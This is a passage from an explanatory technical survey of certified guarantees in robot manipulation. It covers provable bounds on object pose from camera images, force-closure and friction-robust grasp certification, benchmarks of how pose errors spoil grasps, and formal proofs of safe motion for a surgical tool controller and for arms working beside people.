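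1. **Split.** The software divides the range of possible poses into boxes. One box might contain all distances from 0.9 to 1.1 metres.
2. **Enclose.** For each box, it computes a region that contains every image the box could produce. In this box, the corner must appear between columns 368.5 and 379.3.
3. **Discard.** When a photo arrives, the software removes the boxes that could not have produced it. If the corner is in column 390, this box goes.
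4. **Tighten.** If the corner is in column 370, the box stays, but only distances between about 1.06 and 1.08 metres remain possible.

The real method does this for all six numbers of the pose. Each corner of the sign restricts all six, and the true pose must satisfy every restriction. The certified bound consists of the parts of the boxes that have not been ruled out.

The calculation uses approximations that can widen the bound but never exclude the true pose. For angles between 30 and 90 degrees, for instance, the software can replace the sine curve with a straight line plus or minus 0.06, a band wide enough to contain the curve. This may make a region too large, so the software keeps a box it should have discarded, and the final bound is wider than necessary.

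The software carries out the first two steps in advance. For three simulated runway markings, these steps took between ten minutes and two hours. The bounds contained the true pose for all 100 random landing poses.

Ladner and colleagues also tested the method on 138 real images of the triangular sign that marks slow vehicles. They used an event-based camera, which detects edges well because it registers changes in brightness at each pixel. A motion-capture system measured the true poses. The method started from 666 boxes and allowed for noise in up to 1% of the 307,200 pixels. The bound contained the true pose for every image.

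| Images | Boxes left after discarding (average) | Time per image | Volume of pose space left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 89 | 3.39 s | 5.54% |
| After basic noise removal | 49 | 2.14 s | 1.17% |

The volumes sound smaller than they are, because they are volumes in six dimensions. If all six ranges shrank by the same factor, a remaining volume of 1.17% would leave each range at 48% of its original width, since 0.48 multiplied by itself six times is about 0.012. The sideways position started with a range of 1 metre, so it would still be uncertain by almost half a metre. The actual ranges need not shrink evenly, and some may be much tighter. (Whether a bound is tight enough to grasp with also depends on the grip.)

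The 138 successes are mainly evidence that the assumptions held well enough with this camera, sign and room, because if the proof is correct, the bound can miss the true pose only when an assumption fails. The method assumes that the target has a known shape made of flat polygons, that it is clearly visible, and that nothing else is in the image. Noise must also stay within the 1% limit, which Ladner and colleagues chose empirically, and must never erase pixels along the target's edges. Bad weather or deliberate tampering could break these conditions.

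No robot grasped anything in these tests. A mug is also a much harder target than a sign because it is curved and its outline has no fixed corners. An engineer could attach a flat sign to the tray that holds the mug, but would then also have to assume where the mug sits on the tray.

### A pose network with a built-in error bound

Searching through boxes takes seconds, while a neural network can estimate a pose in milliseconds. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) try to give such a network a worst-case guarantee. They build an image generator without training, setting all its parameters from the geometry of the target and the camera. They then use its images to train a second network that recovers the pose.

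They tested the trained network at 1.58 million poses of the slow-vehicle sign, arranged on a grid with steps of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. The largest position error was 375.4 millimetres. To cover the poses between the grid points, they add an allowance:

error ≤ ε + (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1)

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid step. L₁ limits how much the image can change for a given change of pose, and L₂ limits how much the network's answer can change for a given change of image. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. Santa Cruz and colleagues use δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.165, which gives a position bound of 375.4 + 50 × 1.165, or about 434 millimetres. The orientation bound is 21.8 degrees. For a set of runway markings, the bounds are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees.

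These are wide bounds for a sign at most 1.5 metres away. The network's median error was much smaller, at 57 millimetres, though the best conventional methods had a median error below 4 millimetres on the poses they could solve.

The allowance also has a mathematical gap. The generator's images are black and white, so two different images differ by at least one whole pixel. If L₁ were 1 per millimetre, two poses less than a millimetre apart would always produce the same image. Neighbouring grid points would then share an image too, because you can move from one to the other in steps of less than a millimetre. Yet Santa Cruz and colleagues found that no two poses on the grid produced the same image, so the limit cannot hold everywhere. Their half a million test poses don't settle the matter, because those also came from the grid. The 434 millimetres is better read as a carefully tested estimate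 than as a proved bound.

Their method for clutter would be useful on a workbench. They divide the range of poses into regions and, for each region, compute a mask of every pixel the target could cover in any of that region's poses. They then delete everything in the photo outside the mask, and a detector checks whether what remains looks like the target. If no clutter falls inside the mask for the region containing the target's true pose, the theory guarantees a single pose within the error bound. If a little clutter does, it guarantees a list of candidate poses, at least one of which is within a somewhat wider bound.

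This assumes that any clutter left inside the mask affects fewer pixels than the noise limit allows. A spoon lying beside the target would probably be harmless, but one lying across it might not be. The masks also rely on the same reasoning about grid steps. Santa Cruz and colleagues tried the method with 27 masks on 1,320 real camera frames of runway markings. The poses covered only 20 centimetres in each of two directions and about 11 degrees in one angle.

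### Bounds calibrated on data

Objects without a flat shape need another approach, such as conformal prediction, which allows a small chance of error. Yang and Pavone applied it to keypoints in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023). They measured the errors of an already trained network on 200 calibration images whose true keypoints were known.

Yang and Pavone score each calibration image by its worst keypoint. The score is the distance in pixels between the keypoint's true and detected positions, multiplied by the network's confidence, so a confident mistake counts for more. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 20th largest of the 200 scores as the limit. In a new image, they draw a circle around each detected keypoint, with a radius equal to the limit divided by the network's confidence in that keypoint.

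The guarantee follows from how the new image's score ranks among the calibration scores. Suppose the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that shuffling all 201 would not change their statistics. Its score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It exceeds the limit only if it is among the 20 highest of the 201 scores, which has a probability of just under 10%. Otherwise, every true keypoint lies inside its circle. The argument requires no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

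Exchangeability is easily violated. For example, consecutive video frames resemble each other, so a robot that calibrates on one video and then drives elsewhere has no guarantee. Yang and Pavone used LM-O, a dataset of 1,214 photos of eight objects on a table, partly because its makers spread the camera positions evenly around the objects and took at most one photo from each position.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over images. With 200 calibration images, a particular set will usually give a true rate between about 86% and 94%. Because the rate is averaged over images, the circles could fail for nearly every photo taken from behind the object if they rarely failed for the others.

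To get from keypoints to a pose, Yang and Pavone collect all the poses that would put every keypoint inside its circle. If the circles contain the true keypoints, this set must contain the true pose, so the 90% guarantee for the keypoints also holds for the pose. In their tests, the set contained the true pose in about 90% of images at the 90% setting and about 60% at the 60% setting. The test images included the 200 calibration images, which makes the test a little too easy. Some sets were nearly useless because they allowed an orientation error of up to 180 degrees.

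Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, aim for tighter and faster bounds. They start with a separate bound for each keypoint:

P(error of keypoint i ≤ rᵢ) ≥ 1 − αᵢ

The error is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances in pixels, so the keypoint lies in a square around the detected spot. With αᵢ = 0.1, each square contains its keypoint at least 90% of the time. A pose belongs to the pose constraint set if it puts every keypoint in front of the camera and inside its square.

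This set has an awkward shape that a motion planner can't easily use, so Shaikewitz and colleagues compute an ellipsoid that is guaranteed to enclose it. A quick version takes 39 milliseconds and a tighter one takes 548. On LM-O, the tighter version reduced the median volume of possible positions from 2.7 litres to 0.29. Most of the remaining uncertainty lies along the line of sight, because moving an object slightly nearer or farther barely changes its image.

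### Why ten good keypoints can make a poor pose

Separate 90% guarantees for ten keypoints give, in the worst case, no guarantee about the object's pose. Suppose each keypoint has a 90% square and a robot takes 100 photos, so each keypoint falls outside its square in ten of them. If no two keypoints miss in the same photo, every photo has one miss, and the pose constraint set may not contain the true pose in any of them. The union bound accounts for this case by adding the individual chances of failure, which leaves a guaranteed success rate of 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.

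If the misses are independent, all ten keypoints are inside their squares with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the misses always happen together, perhaps because glare ruins every keypoint at once, the probability is 90%. Real misses probably fall between these two cases.

Shaikewitz and colleagues measured how often each bound contained the true value in three datasets, including YCB-V, which contains photos of household objects, and CAST, which is drone footage of a remote-controlled car. The ellipsoidal bounds are faster to compute.

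| Dataset and setting | Keypoints in their squares | True pose in the constraint set | True pose in the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-O, 90% | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| LM-O, 60% | 60.2% | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| YCB-V, 90% | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| YCB-V, 60% | 47.4% | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| CAST, 90% | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| CAST, 60% | 58.3% | 5.6% | 19.5% |

On LM-O at the 90% setting, the keypoints did as promised, while the pose constraint set contained the true pose in only 68.5% of cases. That is better than independent misses would give for the 8 to 11 keypoints per object, so the misses do tend to coincide. (The hand-made labels in these datasets contain errors of their own, which blur all of these figures.)

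Shaikewitz and colleagues call it a coincidence that the ellipsoid's coverage, at 91.1%, recovers the promised 90%. The ellipsoid has to enclose the whole constraint set, so it also includes some space outside the set, and the true pose often lies there, though nothing guarantees this. At the 60% setting, the ellipsoid contained only 45.8% of true poses. A tighter ellipsoid would be more useful to a robot, but it would include less extra space and probably contain fewer true poses.

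Shaikewitz and colleagues present this loss as a correction to Yang and Pavone's claim that the 90% carries over to the pose, but the two groups calibrated differently. Yang and Pavone scored each image on its worst keypoint, which gave them one 90% guarantee for all the keypoints together, and their claim follows from that guarantee. However, with this method one unreliable keypoint enlarges every circle. Requiring 99% for each of the ten keypoints would also give a joint guarantee of 90%, since 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, but it too requires larger squares.

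The YCB-V rows show how coverage can miss its target when exchangeability is in doubt. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 computer-generated images, which they consider more realistic for a working robot than labelling photos from the place where it will operate. The keypoint squares contained slightly more than 90% of the keypoints at the 90% setting, but only 47.4% at the 60% setting. For CAST, they calibrated on 200 frames drawn at random from the same footage as the test frames. This restores exchangeability, but a working robot can't be calibrated on images it hasn't taken yet.

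### Symmetric objects and changed light

The next component can assume that a worst-case bound holds, as long as the bound's own assumptions do. A 90% bound may fail on up to one photo in ten even when everything works as intended, and the chance of at least one failure grows with each step of a task.

Symmetry causes trouble for both. A mug turned about its axis looks the same as long as its handle stays out of sight. A box search would keep every box that fits the photo, so its bound would remain correct but include all of those orientations. The slow-vehicle sign also looks the same after a third of a turn. This did not arise in Ladner and colleagues' real test, because the sign could turn by at most 15 degrees either way. Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude the symmetric orientations from the range in which their bound applies. Even when they accepted only answers within that range from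 the conventional methods, those methods' orientation errors on the sign reached 82 degrees.

Symmetry is a problem for keypoint methods because a network cannot distinguish identical corners well enough to label each one correctly. Shaikewitz and colleagues left a bowl out of their YCB-V tests for this reason, and state that their bounds don't capture symmetry. Yang and Pavone kept LM-O's egg box, which looks much the same after half a turn. Their pose sets still contained its true pose about 90% of the time, but their single best estimate was accurate in fewer than 1% of images. The network's errors on the egg box were presumably large during calibration, so the resulting circles were large too. The guarantee was valid but would have been little help in picking up the box.

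A change in lighting is a more serious problem because it can make a bound wrong. The blends of Luo and colleagues can include darker and brighter versions of a photo, but only of that photo. For the box search, new light is harmless if it adds fewer noisy pixels than the limit allows and leaves the target's edges visible. Otherwise, the software may discard the box that contains the true pose. The guarantee of Santa Cruz and colleagues also excludes overall changes in lighting and large objects in front of the target.

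Sometimes the software can detect the problem. If the box search discards every box, some assumption must have failed. If no pose fits all the keypoint circles, at least one circle has missed its keypoint, although this may just be one of the misses that a 90% guarantee allows. In both cases, the robot can stop or take another photo. But a wrong set of poses is usually not empty, so these checks don't catch it. For example, a robot calibrated under ceiling lights can keep reporting 90% bounds in low evening sun after the true rate has fallen, with no sign of the change in the calculation.

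## Can the grip itself be certified?

A robot can drop a mug even when it has located it exactly. Engineers can prove that a set of finger contacts can resist any push or twist, but the usual proof assumes that the fingers are already in place on an object of known shape and friction. Researchers have also produced certificates for the motion before the grip, and for grips on surfaces known only roughly. Both kinds depend on assumptions that may not hold in an ordinary pick.

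### Force closure

A fingertip can push both into a surface and along it. Under Coulomb's law of friction, it doesn't slip as long as the force along the surface is at most μ times the force into it, where μ is the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this rule form the friction cone, which is centred on the surface normal, the line perpendicular to the surface. If μ is 0.5, the cone extends 26.6 degrees from the normal.

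A force on an object usually twists it as well as pushing it. A wrench describes both effects with six numbers, three for the force and three for the torque. A grip has force closure if the fingers can resist any disturbing wrench with forces inside their friction cones. This is the standard definition, as given in *Toward An Analytic Theory of Intrinsic Robustness for Dexterous Grasping* (Li, Culbertson and Ames, 2024).

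To test this, software replaces each cone with a pyramid and computes the wrench that a force along each edge would produce. If the fingers share a fixed total pressing force, the wrenches they can produce fill the convex hull of these edge wrenches, the smallest convex shape containing them all. The grip has force closure if the zero wrench lies strictly inside the hull, because the fingers can then produce at least a small wrench in every direction.

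Take a block 60 millimetres wide, seen from above, with a finger at the middle of its left side, another at the middle of its right side, and μ = 0.5. In this flat picture a wrench has only three numbers: the force to the right, the force up the page, and the torque. If one unit of torque is 1 newton acting at a distance of 30 millimetres, the edge wrenches for 1 newton of pressing force are:

- left finger: (1, 0.5, −0.5) and (1, −0.5, 0.5)
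- right finger: (−1, 0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5, −0.5)

These are the corners of a tetrahedron. They add up to zero, so the zero wrench is at its centre and the grip has force closure in the plane. (In three dimensions, two hard fingertips cannot stop the block from turning about the line between them. That takes a third finger or wide, soft pads.)

The usual measure of quality, the Ferrari–Canny metric, is the distance from the zero wrench to the nearest face of the hull. It is the size of the smallest disturbance that can break the grip. For the block, one of the nearest faces lies on the plane x + 2y + 2z = 1, so the distance is 1/√(1 + 4 + 4), or one third. If the fingers share 30 newtons of pressing force, they can therefore resist any disturbance smaller than 10. The result depends on how the engineer weighs torque against force, so two published scores may not be comparable.

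### What the measure leaves out

The calculation uses one value for friction. If the right-hand finger lands 20 millimetres too far along its side of the block, the line between the fingers slants by 18.4 degrees. Two fingers have force closure in the plane only if this line lies inside both friction cones. It does when μ is 0.5, but if the block is wet and μ is 0.3, the cones extend only 16.7 degrees and the grip loses force closure.

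*FIRMGrasp* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) replaces the single friction value with a range of likely values. For a 90% guarantee, it averages the lowest tenth of the range and computes the quality measure at that average. Less friction only narrows the cones, so a grip that has force closure at this value also has it at every higher one. At least 90% of the likely values are higher, so the grip has force closure with at least 90% probability, provided that the assumed range is right.

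They scored 1,599 grasps by two robot hands. Of the grasps that had force closure at the nominal friction, 53% lost it at the low friction value. In simulated picks, the usual measure ranked a successful grasp above a failed one 67% of the time and the new measure 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they set the friction coefficient to 0.2, 70% of the grasps that passed the new test survived a lift and a sideways pull, against 25% of those that passed only the old one. A grasp that passes the new test can fail without violating the guarantee, which covers only whether suitable forces exist at the planned contacts. The hand may not apply those forces, and the contacts may move.

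Enwerem, Baras and Belta explain in *graspit-py* (2026), a paper about grasp-planning software, that an error in friction changes what the contacts can bear, whereas an error in pose changes which contacts form. The software therefore has to simulate closing the hand again for each possible pose. In a 2012 paper on pose error, Weisz and Allen show a planned grasp with a quality of 0.17 that lost force closure when they turned it by 20 degrees and shifted it by 1 centimetre.

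De Farias, Marturi and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneous Tactile Exploration and Grasp Refinement for Unknown Objects*, add the centre of mass to the list of uncertain quantities. A 1-kilogram bottle held 50 millimetres from its centre of mass exerts a torque of about 0.5 newton metres on the grip, and its centre of mass moves as the bottle empties.

A high score gives a grip some tolerance of these errors. Li, Culbertson and Ames proved that a grip keeps force closure if every edge wrench stays within a distance ε of its planned value, where ε is the Ferrari–Canny score. For the centred block, ε is one third, which covers a drop in friction from 0.5 to about 0.27. The guarantee can be very conservative, since that grip would have force closure in the plane at any friction above zero.

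Li, Culbertson and Ames also tested the idea on a real four-fingered hand with eight objects, including a mug. A planner that maximised a fast substitute for the score succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, while one that required only force closure succeeded in 21. They excluded about 15% of attempts, in which an inaccurate 3D model caused the hand to strike the object before grasping it. This was reasonable in a test of grips, but in a working robot those attempts would be failures. If they were spread evenly between the planners, including them would lower the better planner's success rate from 85% to about 72%.

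### Certifying the approach

Even when the hand doesn't knock the object away, one finger usually touches it first and pushes it. Many grasps work only because the object then happens to slide into a stable position that nobody planned. *Certified Grasping* (Aceituno-Cabezas, Ballester and Rodriguez, 2019) tried to plan finger motions that force the object into the intended position. The method combines three certificates, which are easiest to see with the block and a gripper whose two jaws start 85 millimetres apart.

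| Certificate | What it proves | The block between two closing jaws |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The object cannot leave a known set of poses | The block's centre stays within a range of 25 mm |
| Convergence | The fingers' motion shrinks this set to a single pose | The range shrinks to zero as the jaws close from 85 to 60 mm |
| Observability | The positions of the fingers reveal the object's final pose | The block's centre is midway between the jaws |

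On a table, the object can also slide in a second direction and turn, so its pose has three numbers. For invariance, the fingers must form a cage, which surrounds the object so that it can move a little but cannot escape. To check a cage, the software considers the object at a series of fixed orientations. At each one, the positions that a finger blocks must form a closed loop around the object's position. The loops at neighbouring orientations must also join up, so that the object cannot escape by turning as it slides. At some angle in each direction, the enclosed space shrinks to nothing, and the object can turn no further.

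Convergence requires that the cage stays closed as the fingers move and that the two limiting angles get closer together at every step, until only the intended pose is left. Observability requires that any small movement of the object pushes against a finger. This condition fails if all the surface normals at the contacts pass through one point, because the object could turn slightly around that point without the fingers registering it.

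Aceituno-Cabezas and colleagues wrote these conditions as constraints in an optimisation problem and used a standard solver to find a path for the fingers. They generated 12 random polygons with four to six sides, and the solver found a path for each within 45 seconds. In simulation, four disc-shaped fingers followed these paths and brought the polygons to their intended poses from many starting poses, rotated by up to 15 degrees either way.

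They then used a two-armed robot with thin cylindrical fingers to grasp four flat objects, ten times each. The objects started at random poses, turned by up to 22.5 degrees, and the robot used no sensor feedback while moving. Every run ended at the intended pose. Simulations had determined the permitted set of starting poses, and a camera helped place each object within it, so the hardware runs did not rest on the proof alone.

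They simulated grasps of a T-shaped object from 100 starting poses, comparing the certified motion with a planner that chose contacts with force closure and moved each finger straight towards its contact. The certified motion always brought the object to the intended pose. The other planner often left it somewhere else, and its average error was orders of magnitude larger. This is strong evidence that planning the approach controls where the object ends up. It is weaker evidence about picking things up, because the comparison measured the final pose and not whether the fingers held the object, and a mug that ends up 2 centimetres off target may still be held firmly.

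The certificates apply to a two-dimensional world without friction, with point fingers and an object whose outline is a known polygon. The 2023 journal version of *Certified Grasping* keeps these assumptions. With friction, an object can jam between the fingers in a pose that the theory rules out. None of the 40 real runs jammed, but the proof doesn't exclude jamming. The model also doesn't cover lifting, because without friction the object would slide down between vertical fingers. Force closure needs friction to hold a mug with a few fingers, but these certificates assume there is none, so the two proofs can't simply be combined.

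### Uncertain surfaces

*PONG* (Li, Culbertson and Ames, 2023) also models friction in three dimensions, but it again considers the grip once the fingers are in place. The method, Probabilistic Object Normals for Grasping, assumes that the robot knows where each finger touches but is uncertain which way the surface faces there. If the surface tilts, the friction cone tilts with it, and the grip may lose force closure.

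The method computes a lower bound on the probability of force closure in four steps.

1. **Model the tilt.** It treats the surface direction at each finger as an average direction plus a random tilt. The tilts follow a bell curve and are independent of one another.
2. **Find the tolerable tilts.** For each finger, it searches in several directions for the largest tilt that is certain to preserve force closure, whatever tolerable tilts occur at the other fingers.
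3. **Draw a polygon.** It joins these largest tilts into a polygon. Every tilt inside the polygon is tolerable.
4. **Multiply.** It computes the probability that each finger's tilt falls inside its polygon, and multiplies the results.

With three fingers and a probability of 0.9 for each, the bound is 0.9³, or about 73%. The true probability may be much higher, because some combinations of tilts outside the polygons also preserve force closure. *Toward Cloud-Based Grasping with Uncertainty in Shape*, an earlier paper by Kehoe, Berenson and Goldberg, computed a similar lower bound for two-jawed grippers when the object's outline and centre of mass are uncertain.

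Li, Culbertson and Ames assumed a bell curve for the errors in their surface directions instead of measuring those errors. They assigned more uncertainty to places where the surface curves sharply, because a small error in position changes the direction a lot near an edge. This is a sensible way to keep fingers away from edges. But the resulting number is a guaranteed probability only for surfaces that vary in the assumed way, and on a real mug it is better read as a score.

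The bound worked fairly well as a score. In 1,000 simulated grasps of five awkward objects, including a teacup and a tape dispenser, 59% succeeded. Among the 354 grasps with a bound of at least 0.05, 75% succeeded. About half of the remaining grasps also succeeded, so a low bound is poor evidence that a grasp will fail, and a robot that skipped all such grasps would miss many good ones.

Li, Culbertson and Ames tried ten grasps on each of three objects with a real robot hand. The hand picked up a partly transparent tea bottle six times, an open milk carton seven times, and a shiny transparent goblet seven times. The robot had built its 3D models from photos, and the models were often missing parts of the surfaces. Three of the four failures on the bottle were attempts to pinch its cap from above, where the model was poor, while every success was a grasp from the side. The bound assumes that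 the robot knows where its fingers touch the object, so it did not apply to the grasps where the cap was missing from the model.

Li, Culbertson and Ames later found that their fast, non-probabilistic substitute for the Ferrari–Canny score predicted success in simulation about as well as PONG. PONG's more elaborate theory may prove worthwhile once a vision system can estimate uncertainty realistically for each part of a surface. Until then, it is mainly useful for ranking candidate grasps.

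### How accurate must the pose be?

A gripper that opens to 85 millimetres and is centred on the 60-millimetre block has (85 − 60)/2 = 12.5 millimetres of clearance on each side. If it is off-centre by more than that, a finger comes down on top of the block.

| Certified limit on the sideways error | Smallest possible gap beside the block | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 4.5 mm | Both fingers are certain to clear the block |
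| 15 mm | None: a finger may overlap the block by 2.5 mm | No guarantee, although most attempts may succeed |

The arm's own positioning error uses up part of the same clearance, and rotation can matter more, though not for a round jar. If the block is square and the fingers are as wide as the block, a turn of 10 degrees increases the width that has to fit between them to 69.5 millimetres. This leaves less than 7.8 millimetres on each side, so the 8-millimetre bound no longer guarantees a fit.

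Most of the position bounds from camera images are far too wide for this gripper. Even the tighter ellipsoids for objects on a table had a median volume equal to that of a sphere with a 41-millimetre radius. Some may still be narrow enough sideways for a gripper that approaches from the camera's direction.

A bound that fits also doesn't prove that the pick will succeed. If the block is 8 millimetres off centre, the nearer finger touches it after moving 4.5 millimetres, then pushes it 8 millimetres before the other finger makes contact. A low block will probably slide into place, as the convergence certificate for the jaws assumes, but a tall bottle may fall over.

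### Pose errors in 18.9 million simulated grasps

In *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026) measured how often errors of this kind spoil a grasp. They used 21 household objects and nine grippers, including the Robotiq 2F-85, which has the 85-millimetre opening used in the example. For each object and gripper, they collected grasps that worked in simulation when the pose was exactly right. Then they ran pose-estimation software on real photos of the objects, placed each simulated object at its true pose, and aimed the simulated gripper at the estimated one.

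With poses from FoundationPose, 89.9% of the grasps still worked. With MegaPose, another widely used program, only 59.4% did, and in many of the failures the fingers missed the object or let it slip. Every grasp had worked with the true pose, so the failures came from errors in the pose estimates. Small errors often did no harm, but the success rate dropped sharply once errors passed a certain size, as the clearance calculation would suggest. Errors in 3D position predicted failure well, but errors in rotation alone predicted it poorly. The distance in pixels between the estimated and true object in the image was also a poor predictor, so a vision program can score well on a test that compares images and still make the gripper miss.

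Burde and colleagues also replaced the exact 3D models with eight kinds of model reconstructed from photos. Flawed models greatly reduced the number of workable grasps the planner could find, mainly because the gripper collided with the object. One method that produced smooth surfaces yielded about as many workable grasps as the exact models. When enough workable grasps remained and FoundationPose estimated the pose, planning with a reconstructed model lowered success only slightly. For this kind of gripping, improving the pose estimate seems to matter more than perfecting the model, unless the model is so poor that the planner finds too few workable grasps.

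The percentages are averages over all the workable grasps, including delicate ones, so a robot that chose its most tolerant grasp each time could do better. But the simulation also made grasping easier than it would be in reality. The friction coefficient was always 0.5, and there was no table to hit. Burde and colleagues also held each object in place without gravity until the gripper had closed, so a grasp that would have knocked over a real bottle could still count as successful.

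## Which parts of an arm's control and motion have been proved safe?

An arm's motion is easier to verify than its vision or grip because the manufacturer knows the lengths and masses of its links, software sets its speed, and a property such as "the tool never crosses this plane" is easy to write as a formula. Researchers have proved properties of this kind for a surgical robot and for arms that work beside people. They have also checked the decision logic of a robot that hands objects over.

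### A surgical tool that must stay inside its boundaries

An experimental robot at Johns Hopkins University helps surgeons operate at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the robot moves it at a speed that depends on how hard the surgeon pushes. Before the operation, the surgeon defines flat boundaries, called virtual fixtures, around the region where the tool may go. Far from a boundary, the tool moves freely. In the slow zone, within a distance D of a boundary, the robot resists more as the tool gets closer.

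The first version of the controller kept the tool inside its boundaries in tests, but near a boundary it slowed every motion, even those away from the boundary. The designers wrote a second version that slows only motion towards the boundary. In a slow zone of width D, a tool at distance d from the boundary keeps a fraction d/D of its approach speed, so it approaches at half speed in the middle of the zone. The designers noticed that the calculation behaved oddly where boundaries meet at acute angles, but weren't sure whether this mattered in practice. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that the tool stays inside its boundaries.

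A Dafny proof like the one about the rocket nozzle covers only steps of computation. A surgical tool also moves between those steps, so Kouskoulas and colleagues used differential dynamic logic, which covers both. Its models, called hybrid programs, combine ordinary program steps with differential equations that let time pass. For one boundary, the program is a short loop:

1. The surgeon pushes with some force. The program leaves its value open, so a proof must cover every value.
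2. The tool moves for a while, following the equation for its present zone.
3. The loop repeats any number of times.

The safety property is safe → [ctrl] safe, where "ctrl" is the program and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". It means that if the tool starts on the safe side, it is on the safe side whenever the program ends. Since the program may end at any moment, the tool never leaves the safe side.

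The proof's loop invariant is that the tool is on the safe side of the boundary. If the surgeon pushes steadily towards the boundary from a distance d₀ in the slow zone, and the tool would move at speed v without resistance, its distance after time t is d₀e^(−vt/D). That distance shrinks but never reaches zero. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this version safe for one boundary in two dimensions.

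However, the equation assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while the real software can take up to 18.2 milliseconds between decisions. In that time, a tool moving at 100 millimetres per second travels 1.8 millimetres, enough to cross a 1-millimetre slow zone and the boundary beyond it before the software responds. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path until the next decision. It distinguishes seven kinds of path and slows the tool in the three that would cross the boundary.

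This design is provably safe for one boundary, but the proof failed for several boundaries, and the failed attempt produced a counterexample. For example, suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30 degrees, with the tool between them, and the surgeon keeps pushing it horizontally into the corner at 10 millimetres per second.

- The controller first removes the motion into the ceiling. This deflects the tool downwards, so it now moves towards the floor at 4.3 millimetres per second.
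- The controller then removes the motion into the floor. The tool moves horizontally again, at 7.5 millimetres per second, and goes through the ceiling.

Handling the floor first doesn't help, because the correction for the ceiling then pushes the tool through the floor.

The replacement multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a single factor between 0 and 1. This slows the tool without changing its direction, so a correction for one boundary can't push it towards another. Suppose the surgeon's push would move the tool 2 millimetres towards a boundary 1 millimetre away, and 1 millimetre towards another boundary 0.3 millimetres away. The first boundary allows a factor of up to 0.5 and the second up to 0.3, so the controller uses 0.3. However, the tool can't slide along a boundary while the surgeon pushes into it, and Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic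 System Control Software*, describe the contact as sticky.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new controller safe for any number of flat boundaries, at any angles, in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

The proof covers only the inputs its model allows, although the paper describes the result as covering all possible inputs. The model assumes that the surgeon's force changes at a steady rate between decisions, and that the controller has this rate when it predicts. If the surgeon's hand twitches 5 milliseconds after a decision, the proof doesn't cover the next 13 milliseconds. The model also treats the tool's position as exact and simplifies how the robot converts force into speed. The proof applies to the controller's design but not to the code that would run on the robot, and the paper reports no trial of the new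 controller on hardware.

*Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* describes a proof that a software library for surgical robots passes data between concurrent programs without corrupting it. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, an Aalborg University project, enclosed unsafe regions in mathematical barriers that the tool must not cross, and ran the resulting controllers on a first-generation da Vinci surgical robot.

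### Checking each motion before the arm makes it

Unlike the boundaries a surgeon sets, people beside an arm move around, so a group at the Technical University of Munich verifies each short motion just before the arm makes it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) presents the group's method, SARA shield, which repeats four steps every few milliseconds.

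1. **Add a stop.** It takes the next short piece of the motion that the planner wants and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. **Predict the arm.** It computes all the space that the arm could occupy until it has stopped, allowing for imperfect control.
3. **Predict the person.** It computes all the space that each body part could reach in the same time at up to 1.6 metres per second, allowing for measurement error and delay.
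4. **Compare.** If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the short motion. Otherwise it brakes, using the manoeuvre that passed the check most recently.

Suppose the gripper takes 0.2 seconds to brake and travels 10 centimetres while doing so. A person's hand can move 32 centimetres in that time. With 3 centimetres added for errors, the motion is certain to pass the check if the hand is more than 45 centimetres away.

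The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and every later motion comes with a stop that has already passed the check. By induction, the arm can always stop in time. The guarantee doesn't rule out a person walking into the stationary arm. KeYmaera's *Case Study*, a page about proofs in differential dynamic logic, calls the corresponding property of wheeled robots "passive safety".

A robot that always stops before contact can't hand a person an object. An earlier version of the shield, used in the simulated benchmark *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), could instead slow the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact. The newer version permits faster contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that might hit it, and whether the person could be trapped.

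For example, the energy limit for an edge that strikes a hand is 0.02 joules if the arm could clamp the hand against something, and 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away. At an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of 10 and 42 centimetres per second. The shield rules out clamping against a table if the gap between arm and table is wider than the body part, or if the whole link is moving away from the table. If it can't rule out clamping, it applies the lower limit.

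These limits come from experiments, and some look inconsistent. The limit for a wedge that hits a free hand is 2 joules, about four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the blunt figure comes from a draft robot-safety standard and the wedge figure from a separate injury study. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues note in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) that the standard's data don't cover edged or pointed contact, and they are measuring limits for such contact on pig tissue. The proof shows only that the arm stays below a limit, so the arm could still injure someone if that limit is too high.

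To measure the loss in productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks beside a stationary arm. They then replayed the recordings with a simulated arm that followed different safety rules.

| Rule | Share of its unrestricted motion that the arm completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
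| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

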